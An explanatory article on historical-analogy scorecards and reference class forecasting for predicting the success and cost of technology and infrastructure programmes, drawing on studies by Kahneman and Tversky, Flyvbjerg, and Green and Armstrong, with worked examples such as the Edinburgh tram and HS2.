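# Historical-analogy scorecards for forecasting the outcomes of new technology programmes

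## What a historical-analogy scorecard is

A historical-analogy scorecard is a way of forecasting how a new technology programme will turn out. The forecaster rates the programme on a fixed list of good and bad factors, multiplies each rating by a weight drawn from past programmes with known outcomes, and adds up the results. Experts separately estimate how bad a failure could be. "Programme" here means an organised effort with a budget, an end date or milestones, and a stated technical aim, so it includes a government's plan to build its first tidal power station but not progress in marine energy generally.

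The term "historical-analogy scorecard" covers a family of methods from different fields rather than a single standard method, and some of these methods lack one of the parts. For example, a forecaster who works from a list of similar past cases may not use any factors, and a firm that scores ideas for new products may never ask about the worst case.

### An invented example

Suppose a government gives an agency $400 million and eight years to build an array of tidal turbines. The programme succeeds if the array delivers its planned output for twelve consecutive months within the eight years. On the day the government approves the money, a forecaster wants to estimate the programme's chance of success. Her scorecard has five factors (some studies call them "cues"). She scores each factor +1 if it is favourable, -1 if it is unfavourable, and 0 if it is mixed or unclear.

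| Factor | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prototype has run at sea | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| One body controls both the money and the design | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| A buyer has committed to the electricity | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most components already work in other machines | 3 | -1 | -3 |
| Political support should outlast the next election | 1 | -1 | -1 |

The score S is the sum of weight times rating over all the factors:

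S = (3 × 1) + (2 × 1) + (2 × 0) + (3 × -1) + (1 × -1) = 1

With these weights, S can range from -11 to +11, so the tidal programme scores almost exactly in the middle. The weights here are made up. A real scorecard would need evidence from the records of earlier programmes to justify counting a prototype three times as heavily as political support.

Adding up the ratings assumes that a good rating can make up for a bad one. In the table, the sea-tested prototype exactly cancels the untried components. That may be wrong, because a good prototype turbine won't save the array if a new kind of seabed connector fails. Some scorecards therefore include a veto rule, which forecasts failure if any one rating is bad enough, whatever the other ratings are.

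To turn a score of 1 into a forecast, the forecaster needs past cases with known outcomes, a rule for combining the factors, and a judgement of how bad failure could be. These are easy to conflate, but any of them can be sound while the others are poor.

A forecaster who has rated 40 earlier energy programmes, each as it looked at its start, can see how those with scores near 1 fared. Without these past cases, S is only the opinion of whoever picked the weights. The combining rule is the addition above, with or without a veto. S does not measure the size of the loss. Two programmes can both score 1 although the failure of one would cost its budget and the failure of the other would also leave wreckage in a shipping lane. Past cases are less help here, because the worst outcomes are rare and a set of 40 may contain none. The forecaster therefore asks engineers for a worst-case judgement, which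 is an estimate of a bad outcome tied to a stated probability, such as a 5% chance that the programme will cost more than $1.1 billion.

### The inside view and the outside view

The agency's own engineers would probably forecast differently. They would estimate how long the foundations, cabling and turbines will each take, add up the estimates and add some time for bad weather. Reasoning from the details of the plan in this way is called the inside view. A forecaster who takes the outside view looks first at how similar programmes turned out, before considering the plan's details.

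In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished "singular" information about the case at hand from "distributional" information about the spread of outcomes in similar cases. For a publisher considering a new novel, information about its author, style and plot is singular, while information about how novels sell is distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. They called the resulting habit in planning an "internal approach" and contrasted it with an "external approach", terms later replaced by "inside view" and "outside view".

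Kahneman and Tversky used arithmetic to explain part of why the inside view produces optimistic plans. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes, the weather holds and nothing else goes wrong. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs can be large. If there are ten independent possible mishaps, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. They thought that adding a margin to the estimate seldom corrects this, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original. They called this tendency towards optimistic plans the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but they noted that it often appears even when planners are penalised for underestimating.

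They still thought the forecaster should use the details, to the extent that those details predict the outcome. In their example, an editor reads a manuscript and thinks that only one book in twenty of its type has impressed him more. Sales are hard to predict from an editor's impression, so the best forecast lies somewhere between the average for such books and the top 5%, where his impression alone might tempt him to place its sales. The weaker the link between impressions and sales, the closer the forecast should be to the average, and if there were no link, it should be the average.

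A scorecard forecasts a programme's outcome by rating it on a fixed list of details. The weights, which set how far each rating moves the forecast, come from other programmes. Details outside the list have no effect on the forecast. This helps prevent special pleading by a programme's supporters, but it also means the scorecard misses any unlisted peculiarity that matters.

Kahneman and Tversky themselves recognised a limit, which is that some prediction problems are essentially unique and have little or no distributional information. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. They offered their remedies as suggestions for better practice, because they had enough experience with them to call them feasible but no systematic evaluation.

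### Base rate, discrimination and calibration

The forecaster's 40 past energy programmes are her reference class, the set of past cases to which she compares the new one. The base rate is the share of that class with the outcome in question. If 16 of the 40 programmes succeeded, the base rate of success is 40%. That would be her forecast if she knew only that the tidal programme belonged to this class.

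Discrimination is how well a method ranks likelier successes above likelier failures. One common measure is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The 16 successes and the 24 failures make 384 pairs, so if the count is 288, discrimination is 288/384, or 0.75. Tossing a coin would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster gives 20 programmes a 30% chance of success and 6 succeed, her 30% was well calibrated. If 12 succeed, her estimate was 30 percentage points too low, though she may still have ranked the programmes in the right order. If 40% of the programmes in a reference class succeeded, someone who answered "40%" for every one would be perfectly calibrated but would have no discrimination, because identical forecasts can't distinguish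 successes from failures.

Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on how the forecast is used. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, call a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. A ministry that must pick three programmes out of ten needs discrimination and can tolerate probabilities that are all somewhat high, while a treasury deciding how much money to reserve in case programmes fail needs calibration.

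To calibrate a scorecard can also mean to set its weights and probabilities from past cases. A scorecard calibrated this way on 40 programmes will nearly always look good on those same 40, so a fair test needs held-out cases, which the forecaster uses only for checking.

### Where the approach comes from

The oldest of these ideas is the plain historical comparison. In the 1960s NASA sponsored a study of what the American railroads could teach about space flight, and the historian Bruce Mazlish edited the result, *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965). The contributors studied particular episodes of railroad history and tried to infer the likely impact of space flight from the railroad's impact in similar areas. Launius (2014), in *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce*, praises the volume as railroad history but judges that it offered no compelling analogue for space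 flight. Thomas Hughes, one of its essayists, had remarked that space was a completely new arena of activity.

Even if rockets resemble locomotives, the railroad is only one case, so a forecaster who relies on it alone gets a base rate of either 0% or 100%. A history of the railroad, however good, cannot show which of its features determined the outcome, because there are no other cases to compare it with.

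Launius used six cases, among them the telephone industry, Antarctic research stations and the national parks, and planned to ask how each resembles the present situation, how it differs, and what follows. He took these questions from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught decision makers how to use history. He objects that most people draw on history without saying so, relying on personal anecdote and faulty logic, as when they reason from today's cruise holidays to tomorrow's space tourism. He uses his cases to list ways governments have encouraged private investment, such as land grants, tax waivers and contracts for services, which is a sensible use of history but does not give a probability of success.

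In *Technological forecasting for decisionmaking* (1972), Joseph Martino, a US Air Force officer who wrote on forecasting methods, offered a checklist to make historical comparisons more disciplined. It lists dimensions, including the technological, economic, political and social, on which to compare the old situation with the new one before relying on the analogy. The checklist is close to a scorecard's list of factors, but it has no weights fitted to outcomes, so forecasters must judge for themselves whether the analogy holds.

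Li, Garces and Daim (2019), in *Technology forecasting by analogy-based on social network analysis*, name four problems that dog forecasts of this kind:

- **Lack of inherent necessity.** The earlier case did not have to turn out as it did.
- **Historical uniqueness.** No two situations are alike in every respect.
- **Historically conditioned awareness.** People in the new situation may know how the old one ended and act differently because of it.
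- **Casual analogies.** Someone notices a resemblance and never checks it properly.

A larger set of cases helps with some of these problems. Luck in one outcome matters less among 40, and a written rule for admitting cases makes casual choices harder. But adding cases doesn't remove the effect of people having learned from them. Li and colleagues focus on the choice of analogy, which they regard as too subjective. For autonomous vehicles, they compared three candidate technologies using measures of the networks found in patent data, and used those measures to choose the best match. Another analyst could repeat that choice, but only a separate test could show whether technologies with similar patent networks go on to have similar futures.

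The limited evidence on forecasting by single analogies is not encouraging. Schnaars (2009) traced two of the longest-running examples of the twentieth century and found that the analogies misdirected forecasters more than they helped them gauge future demand. Two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, and both concern demand for a technology rather than whether a programme meets its technical aim. Still, they are a reason to distrust a forecast that rests on one striking resemblance.

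Other fields supplied the parts that historical analogy lacked. Researchers on new products built screening models, such as Robert Cooper's well-known NewProd, with weights estimated from products that had already succeeded or failed. Planners of large public works turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which bases its forecasts mainly on the spread of past outcomes.

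### Scorecards and report cards

Many published "scorecards" are not forecasts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. It looks much like the tidal example, with rows of criteria, a rating for each and an overall result. But graders choose the criteria because they think companies ought to behave in these ways, and no one has fitted the grades to a set of past companies with known outcomes, so a C does not correspond to a probability of any outcome. Such a report card can still be useful, because a reader may want to know whether a company publishes its risk assessments, and a poor grade may shame the company into publishing them.

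Asking what would show the total to be wrong helps to identify which kind of document one is reading. If programmes that scored +6 on the tidal scorecard failed as often as programmes that scored -6, the scorecard would be useless as a forecast, however reasonable its factors sounded. By contrast, a company's C grade would still be a fair account of its conduct whether the company went ten years without an accident or had one next month.

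## Defining success and choosing the past cases

The forecaster in the tidal example counts her programme as a success only if the array delivers its planned output for twelve consecutive months within eight years. She has to choose this definition before she collects any past cases, because the same programme can succeed under one definition and fail under another.

The Channel Tunnel, for example, counts as a success in a list of engineering projects but a failure in a list of investments. Engineers finished it, and trains run through it. But *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that it cost twice the forecast, adjusted for inflation, and that its revenue forecasts were as biased as its cost forecasts. The company that operates it stopped paying interest on its loans in 1995. The paper also cites a later analysis that put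 the net loss to the British economy at $17.8 billion.

A programme can also work but fail to attract users. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 44 urban rail projects in which ridership averaged about half the forecast.

The size of a cost overrun depends on which budget it is measured against, so a forecaster who records an overrun must also record the estimate used. The Sydney Opera House had a published budget of A$7 million and cost A$102 million, an overrun of about 1,400%. But the architect's son, Kim Utzon, told Flyvbjerg that politicians had published a figure only an eighth of the real budget, which would make the true overrun about 100%.

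### Technology readiness levels

Agencies often define technical success with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that began at NASA. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. By level 3, experiments suggest that the idea can work. At levels 4 and 5, the main parts work together, first in a laboratory and then in realistic conditions. A prototype of the system works in realistic conditions at level 6 and in its operating environment at level 7. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9, it has worked in real operations.

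In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) used level 8 to check predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They rejected level 9 because a working weapon may go unused for years until there is a war, which depends on politics rather than engineering. They also counted a technology as achieved if anyone in any country sold it or used it experimentally. By this standard, a tidal array that passed its acceptance tests but never supplied a customer would be a success, although it fails the tidal forecaster's definition.

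Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts about ground warfare from five sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76. If a forecast passes when it is at least half true, 66 of the 81 passed, or 81%. If it has to be more than half true, Kott and Perconti's counts imply that 59 passed, or 73%. If it only has to point to a line of research that still looks promising, at least 72 passed, or 89%.

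Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. A class of past software programmes could therefore give far too high a base rate for a programme to build a new engine.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with that of Fye and colleagues (2013), who found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a prediction made 20 years ahead had to come true between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. The two studies also used different forecasts, so the stricter test may not explain the whole gap between their results.

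The forecasters chose what to predict and could have picked easy targets, so the 0.76 is not a general success rate for military technology. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that the forecasters missed. But they made the test harder by removing caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" and by assessing the forecasts about two years before the deadline.

### Reference class forecasting, step by step

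Once she has fixed the outcome, the forecaster can look for cases. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg did most to bring reference class forecasting into public works. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give five steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Find out how each project ended and arrange the results from best to worst. Getting reliable data is usually the slowest part.
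3. Judge by intuition where the new project falls in that range.
4. Estimate how well such intuitions have predicted past results, as a correlation r between 0 (no relation) and 1 (a perfect one).
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average. The lower r is, the further it moves.

The last step uses a formula:

forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In one example, past rail projects cost $7 billion on average, the planner's intuitive estimate is $4 billion, and the correlation between the planner's guesses and real costs (r) is 0.6. The forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. The formula assumes that the planner's guesses vary about as much as real costs do. If they vary more, the forecast should be closer to the $7 billion average.

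A scorecard can replace intuition in the third step, once the forecaster has a way to turn its score into a probability.

British transport officials use a simpler version that leaves out the intuition and adds a percentage, called an uplift, to the project's cost estimate. To find the uplift, they rank past projects by how far each exceeded its estimate. Half the projects overran by no more than the median, so adding the median overrun to a new estimate leaves about a 50% risk of going over budget. Adding the overrun at the 80th percentile leaves about a 20% risk.

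The first use of the method in practice was for Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram in 2004. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, which makes about £319 million. Reviewers compared the line with 46 earlier rail projects. For a 50% risk they needed an uplift of 40%:

£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million

To limit the risk of an overrun to 20%, they needed to add about 57%, which gave £400 million. On these figures, the promoters' budget was more likely than not to be too small.

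The uplifts depend on which past projects are in the class. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) expanded the rail class from 46 projects to 355. The median overrun in the new class was 19% and the 80th percentile was 60%. With these uplifts, the same tram would need a budget of £303 million for a 50% risk of overrun, which is £54 million less than before, and £408 million for a 20% risk, which is almost unchanged.

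The whole range of outcomes is more useful than the average. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending, tells officials to adjust costs, timetables and benefits by the average error of past forecasts. Among the 5,303 IT projects in the transport department's update, the average cost overrun was 42% but the median was zero. The average alone does not show that most of these projects did not overrun and a minority overran badly.

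Because the uplift is based on what projects actually cost, it should correct for dishonest estimates as well as optimistic ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think both are common, since promoters competing for government grants gain by making their projects look cheap. But Flyvbjerg had earlier doubted the method would help much where politics was the main cause of bad estimates. Kahneman was more hopeful, provided an independent body did the checking.

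### The British record

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average overrun was 38% before the change and 5% after it.

The "before" figure comes from a review of 50 large public projects, not all in transport, that the Treasury commissioned in 2002. The "after" figure comes from 39 transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that finished before 2019. Park could not match individual projects, because the government had not kept the older records.

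This fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the effect of the method. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, for which the recommended uplift at a 50% risk was only 15%. If a road estimated at £100 million costs £138 million, the uplift raises its budget to £115 million, which alone reduces the overrun only from 38% to 20%.

Differences in the kinds of project could explain much of the rest. In the transport department's 2020 data, British roads overran their base estimates by an average of 20%. At that rate, a road with a base estimate of £100 million would cost £120 million. That is about 4% over a budget of £115 million, close to the 4.7% Park found for roads. This rough check suggests that the uplift was about right for roads and that 38% was the wrong starting point for them.

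The comparison also can't show that projects became cheaper. Park measured overruns against budgets that included contingency, so a larger budget lowers the overrun even if the road costs just as much. A larger budget may also raise the cost, since managers tend to spend the money they have. Park left out cancelled and unfinished projects, as well as any cost growth before the design was complete. Results varied widely around the 5% average. The median project finished about 5% under budget, while the worst overran by 176%.

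Park also looked at 68 American transport projects, whose planners had not used the method. This comparison helps to rule out the possibility that cost estimates improved everywhere. The American planners set budgets meant to have a 70% chance of no overrun, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. The British planners set theirs for a 50% chance, and 62% of the projects stayed within budget. With only 39 British projects, the 12 points above target could be luck. The American shortfall is too large to be luck, although the two countries differ in more than their forecasting methods.

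A broader review, *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), examined 61 studies, most of which reported that the method gave better estimates than conventional methods. One study found that it did better only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. A long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement. Another, of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

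The hydropower result is a warning for anyone choosing between programmes. Adding the same percentage to every dam's estimate can improve calibration, but it does little for discrimination because it doesn't show which dams are worse than the rest, as a scorecard's factors are supposed to.

The method's most prominent recent failure is High Speed Two (HS2), the railway under construction between London and the West Midlands. The transport department used reference class forecasting to set the project's contingency before committing to build. In May 2026 the transport secretary told MPs that the line would cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. According to Civil Service World's *HS2 reset* (2026), the original figure was £32.7 billion. The new figures are in 2025 prices, so inflation accounts for part of the rise.

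Budzier (2026), in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?*, blames the estimate to which officials applied the uplift. He argues that immature designs and long lists of excluded costs had made it so low that no reasonable percentage uplift could correct it. Budzier runs the firm that supplied the HS2 forecast, so he has an interest in this explanation. However, Stewart (2025), in *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review*, offers independent support, finding that the company building HS2 had consistently failed to produce reliable estimates.

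Still, a low estimate alone does not excuse the forecast, because many past projects also started from low estimates and the uplift already reflects the usual underestimation. Budzier's defence works only if the HS2 estimate was too low by more than usual. Such estimates could become common, since sponsors who know that officials will add an uplift can lower their estimates to offset it. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed several studies that raise this danger.

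### The reference class problem

Every programme belongs to many classes with different base rates, a difficulty philosophers now call the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1876 using the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. The man's estimated chance of living to sixty-one differs considerably depending on whether one counts fifty-year-old Englishmen or people with consumption.

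Suppose a British city plans a driverless tram line with a base estimate of £200 million, and the hardest part is the control software. It is a rail project, a British rail project and arguably an IT project. The Department for Transport data from 2020 give a different forecast for each class:

| Class | Past projects | Share that overran | Budget for a 50% risk | Budget for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
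| Rail, all countries | 355 | 7 in 10 | £238 million | £320 million |
| Rail, Britain only | 18 | 6 in 10 | £224 million | £336 million |
| IT | 5,303 | 4 in 10 | £200 million | £300 million |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so it is no basis for choosing between them. The British rail class appears to be the closest match, but it has only 18 projects. With a sample that small, the true share that overrun could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, a range that includes the other two base rates. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that prepared the data, considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful results.

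One sensible test is whether a feature affects the outcome. If British rail projects overrun about as much as foreign ones, the forecaster can ignore nationality and use all 355. Earlier guidance from the Department for Transport (2004) grouped together transport schemes whose risk of overrun was statistically similar.

But every feature she requires leaves her with fewer cases. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more features made forecasts more accurate but, because the classes shrank, less reliable. For some new technologies, no class is both close enough and large enough.

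She could instead split the budget, applying the rail figures to the track and the IT figures to the software. This would use both kinds of evidence, but she could not treat the two risks as independent, because if the software is late, the city will also have to pay for idle trams and crews.

### Rules for choosing the cases

The forecaster should write down her inclusion criteria before she looks at any outcomes. Otherwise she can adjust the class until she gets the answer she wants. The tram's sponsor, for example, has seen the table and has an incentive to call the tram an IT project, because that lowers the even-odds budget by £38 million. For the tidal array, she might include every publicly funded energy programme that began between 1975 and 2010, had a budget above $100 million in today's money, and aimed to build something new to its country.

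Statistical tests of similarity make this rule harder to follow, because they use the outcomes. Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy Cowi, who assembled the rail class behind the Edinburgh forecast, selected projects with comparable regulations and contracts, then tested whether those projects belonged together. That is reasonable if the forecaster decides in advance which differences to test. If she tries twenty ways of dividing the cases, one of them will probably look important by chance.

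The class should also include cancelled and forgotten programmes. Leaving them out causes survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be recorded. Suppose the tidal forecaster took her 40 energy programmes, 16 of them successes, from an agency's official history. If budget records show another 20 cancelled programmes missing from that history, the base rate of success falls from 40% to 27% (16 of 60).

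Studies of cost overruns are especially prone to this bias, because a cancelled project has no final cost to compare with its estimate. The Department for Transport's 2004 guidance used only completed projects. Cancelled work can also be expensive. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) puts spending on HS2 by March 2026 at £46.8 billion, including money spent on a second phase that the government has since cancelled. Cost forecasters should therefore report the share of projects that were cancelled alongside the overruns of those that were finished.

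A forecaster predicting success or failure should count a cancelled programme as a failure, because it did not meet its aim by the deadline. This applies even if a change of government caused the cancellation, unless her definition of success excluded political causes from the start. She should also select programmes by when they began rather than when they ended. A list of programmes that began after 2003 and finished before 2019 leaves out any that were still struggling in 2019.

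Old budgets and grant lists are better sources of past cases than histories or memory. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the similar projects people easily recall are typically the successful ones. Experts who draw up their own lists of analogies risk the same bias.

Finally, if several classes are defensible, the forecaster should report the result for each instead of choosing one or averaging them without saying so. Sometimes the choice will not matter. If the city can afford £336 million for its tram, it can keep the risk of an overrun to about 20% whichever class is right. If it has only £310 million, the risk stays that low only if IT projects are the right class for the tram, and the sponsor should have to defend that claim before the city signs a contract.

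## Collecting analogies from experts

Budget records and grant lists provide a large reference class only if there have been many similar programmes. A country's first tidal array may have only a handful of precedents, and their files may not record why they went wrong. The people who worked on them may remember, so a forecaster can ask them for past cases, but she needs some protection against experts' selective recall.

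In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) proposed a procedure for collecting analogies from experts. They had described it at greater length in a 2004 working paper of the same title. They suspected that people who reason from analogies stop looking once they find one case that supports their forecast. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable port and looked no further. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

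Even an expert who knows the right cases may not use them unless someone asks. Green and Armstrong retell a story about Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team on a school curriculum in Israel. Each member estimated how long the team would need to prepare its proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months, but the project took eight years. After hearing the estimates, Kahneman asked one member, who had long experience of such work, to think of similar projects. He recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years.

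### The procedure

The person who runs the exercise, called the administrator, does not have to be an expert. There are five steps:

1. The administrator writes a short, accurate description of the new case and lists its possible outcomes, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts whose biases oppose each other.
2. She recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar cases.
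3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity), and picks the listed outcome closest to what happened in it.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule she chose in advance. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating. If two tied, they took the outcome with more support among that expert's analogies.

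The fixed rule is there because Green and Armstrong thought experts good at supplying information but poor at combining it.

One completed form concerns a hostile takeover, in which a telecommunications company had bid $43 a share for the whole of another. The expert, who had more than 20 years' experience of managing conflicts, offered three analogies:

| Analogy | Similarity | Closest outcome for the takeover |
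|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a bank | 8 | Bid succeeds at about $43 |
| Merger of government agencies, carried out under orders | 4 | Bid succeeds at a much higher price |
| Merger of two facilities | 3 | Bidder gets only the mobile business |

The bank has the highest rating, so the forecast is that the bid succeeds at about $43. The rule ignores the other two analogies.

A scorecard needs a probability, but an expert who rates one case 8 and another 4 does not necessarily mean that the first outcome is twice as likely. Dividing up the 15 rating points would make that assumption, giving the $43 outcome a probability of 8/15, or 53%, and the others 27% and 20%. Green and Armstrong also tested four rules that used all the analogies, including one that weighted them in proportion to their ratings. These rules picked the right outcome 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the closest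 analogy alone. Green and Armstrong scored only whether the top choice was right, so we don't know how well any of these rules would work as a source of probabilities.

### Eight conflicts

To test the procedure, Green and Armstrong wrote descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising them where necessary, and emailed them to experts on conflict or forecasting. Each description was at most two pages long and came with three to six possible outcomes. The researchers discarded eight responses from people who recognised the conflict. Averaged over the eight conflicts, unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Guessing would have given 28%.

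However, 44 of the unaided group's 106 forecasts came from experts whom Green and Armstrong had asked for analogies but who could not think of any.

| Conflict | Unaided: share right (forecasts) | Of these, from experts who found no analogy | Structured analogies: share right (forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications takeover | 0% (8) | 8 | 8% (12) |
| Artists' sit-in | 10% (20) | 7 | 27% (11) |
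| Sports players' pay | 18% (11) | 2 | 57% (14) |
| Employee's grievance | 31% (13) | 5 | 36% (14) |
| Investment in new technology | 36% (14) | 6 | 38% (8) |
| Deal with a supermarket chain | 38% (17) | 5 | 50% (12) |
| Dispute over river water | 50% (8) | 8 | 92% (12) |
| Nurses' pay | 73% (15) | 3 | 57% (14) |

The largest gain, 42 percentage points, was in the water dispute. All eight "unaided" experts there had looked for analogies and found none, so the comparison is between people who knew of a similar case and people who did not. It is weak evidence of what the procedure adds. The same is true of the takeover.

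The published figures allow a fairer comparison for the other six conflicts. Among all experts who were asked for analogies, including those who found none, about 43% of forecasts were right, compared with about 32% among experts who were never asked. The gain of roughly 11 points supports the procedure, but Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and the people willing to fill in the longer form may have differed from the rest.

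Better evidence for the fixed rule comes from 22 cases in which an expert completed the form and then made a forecast that did not match the outcome of their own analogies. The experts' forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45% of the time.

Only one of the eight conflicts resembles a decision about a technology programme. A large manufacturer under political pressure was considering an expensive new technology, and the experts forecast how many plants it would commission. Analogies hardly helped. Of the 8 forecasts made with them, 38% were correct, against 36% of the 14 made without them, but these samples were too small to detect anything but a large difference.

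### Who can supply good analogies

In the most quoted result, experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. "Direct" included the experience of people close to them, such as a spouse. This figure is based on 23 forecasts. The other 72 forecasts were right 39% of the time.

The 23 forecasts covered eight conflicts, or about three per conflict. The 60% is an average of the eight conflict scores, so one different answer could change it by about four points.

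It is also unclear what explains the 60%. Thinking of several analogies may improve a forecast, or the people who can think of several may understand the problem better. Experience alone does not seem to explain it. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with fewer, and those who rated themselves highly on similar conflicts did worse than those who didn't. But knowing the particular kind of dispute is different from having a long career, and the study cannot separate that knowledge from the effect of listing cases. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning experts to give one analogy or three.

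For some purposes, this doesn't matter to the forecaster. If she sends the form to 30 marine engineers and relies on those who return two or more projects, including one they worked on, she is using the form to find the right people, and the 60% is the relevant figure. She shouldn't expect the same improvement from pressing an engineer who knows of one project to come up with a second.

Relying on direct experience may worsen survivorship bias, because engineers who stayed in the industry probably spent more of their careers on programmes that survived. The forecaster should therefore check the engineers' lists against old budget records.

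### Two government policies and a training course

In a simpler version, called semi-structured analogies, the experts list and rate their analogies and then make the forecast themselves, without the fixed rule. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tried this on two policies of a European government, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that trained parents in internet safety. Fifty-five experts forecast five quantities, such as the share of eligible students who would buy a laptop, which turned out to be 87%.

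Twenty experts worked unaided and 20 used semi-structured analogies. Ten used the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The other five met over dinner. Each listed analogies and made forecasts before the group agreed on an answer. Compared with unaided judgement, the average percentage error was 8.4% lower with analogies, 27% lower with Delphi and 54.4% lower for the dinner group.

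The 8.4% depends on a single question, how many weeks it would take for half the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. The answer was 3.5 weeks. Unaided experts missed by 7.5 weeks on average and those using analogies by 5.1, which are much larger percentage errors than those on the other questions. Without that question, the average error is about 65% for unaided experts and 72% for those using analogies, so the experts using analogies did worse. The experts recalled only about one analogy each, so they had little to work with.

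The dinner group's seemingly more impressive result comes from a single group. All five members had high expertise, compared with 8 of the 20 people in the analogies group. Their individual forecasts before the discussion had an average error of about 64%, compared with 95% for unaided experts and 43% for the group's final answers, so more than half of the improvement came before they compared notes. Choosing good experts probably explains much of the improvement.

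Teaching people to use analogies has had a modest effect at best. Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, ran a nine-month tournament with 14 geopolitical questions. They randomly assigned 314 participants to a standard 40-minute forecasting course or to the same course with 20 extra minutes, of which only 8 covered structured analogies and 12 covered breaking a question into parts. Because the extra time covered both methods, the study cannot isolate the effect of analogies.

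Among those who stayed to the end, 22 of 109 with the extra training were consistently in the top quarter, compared with 14 of 86 without it, a difference well within the range of chance. Scores across the whole group were slightly better with the extra training. But about 69% of the participants with extra training stayed, compared with 55% of the others, and this difference in dropout could by itself produce a small difference in scores. Katsagounos and colleagues state in the article's highlights that training on structured analogies improves performance, but their data don't support so firm a statement.

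### A disguised space mission

Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues (2022) ran the test closest to a technology programme, reported in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. They gave MBA students with at least three years' experience in industry a description of a real but unnamed European mission to another planet, costing £250 million to £300 million. The students estimated how far the mission would achieve five scientific objectives, such as mapping the planet's surface, by choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 81–100%. The correct band was 61–80%. All the students also answered two yes-or-no questions correctly.

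| Method | Time allowed | Share right | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 5 minutes | 22.64% | 12 of 53 |
| Semi-structured analogies | 15 minutes | 27.27% | 12 of 44 |
| Groups of six or seven, using analogies | 3 hours | 57.14% | 4 of 7 |

Guessing would give 20%. The last column is a reconstruction and does not quite match the article's text, which mentions 45 students using analogies and eight groups. Neither number can produce the published percentage. The missing group may have used another method, because Litsiou's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting the success of megaprojects with Judgmental Methods* (2021), describes the same experiment with an additional team that used Delphi. She left out that team's result as too small to be informative.

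If these counts are right, 12 students chose the correct band without analogies and 12 with them. The percentage rose only because fewer students took part the second time, so the rise is not evidence that analogies helped.

Four of the seven groups were right, which is a better result but could be due to chance. If each group had only the same 27% chance of being right as a student working with analogies, four or more would be right about 9% of the time.

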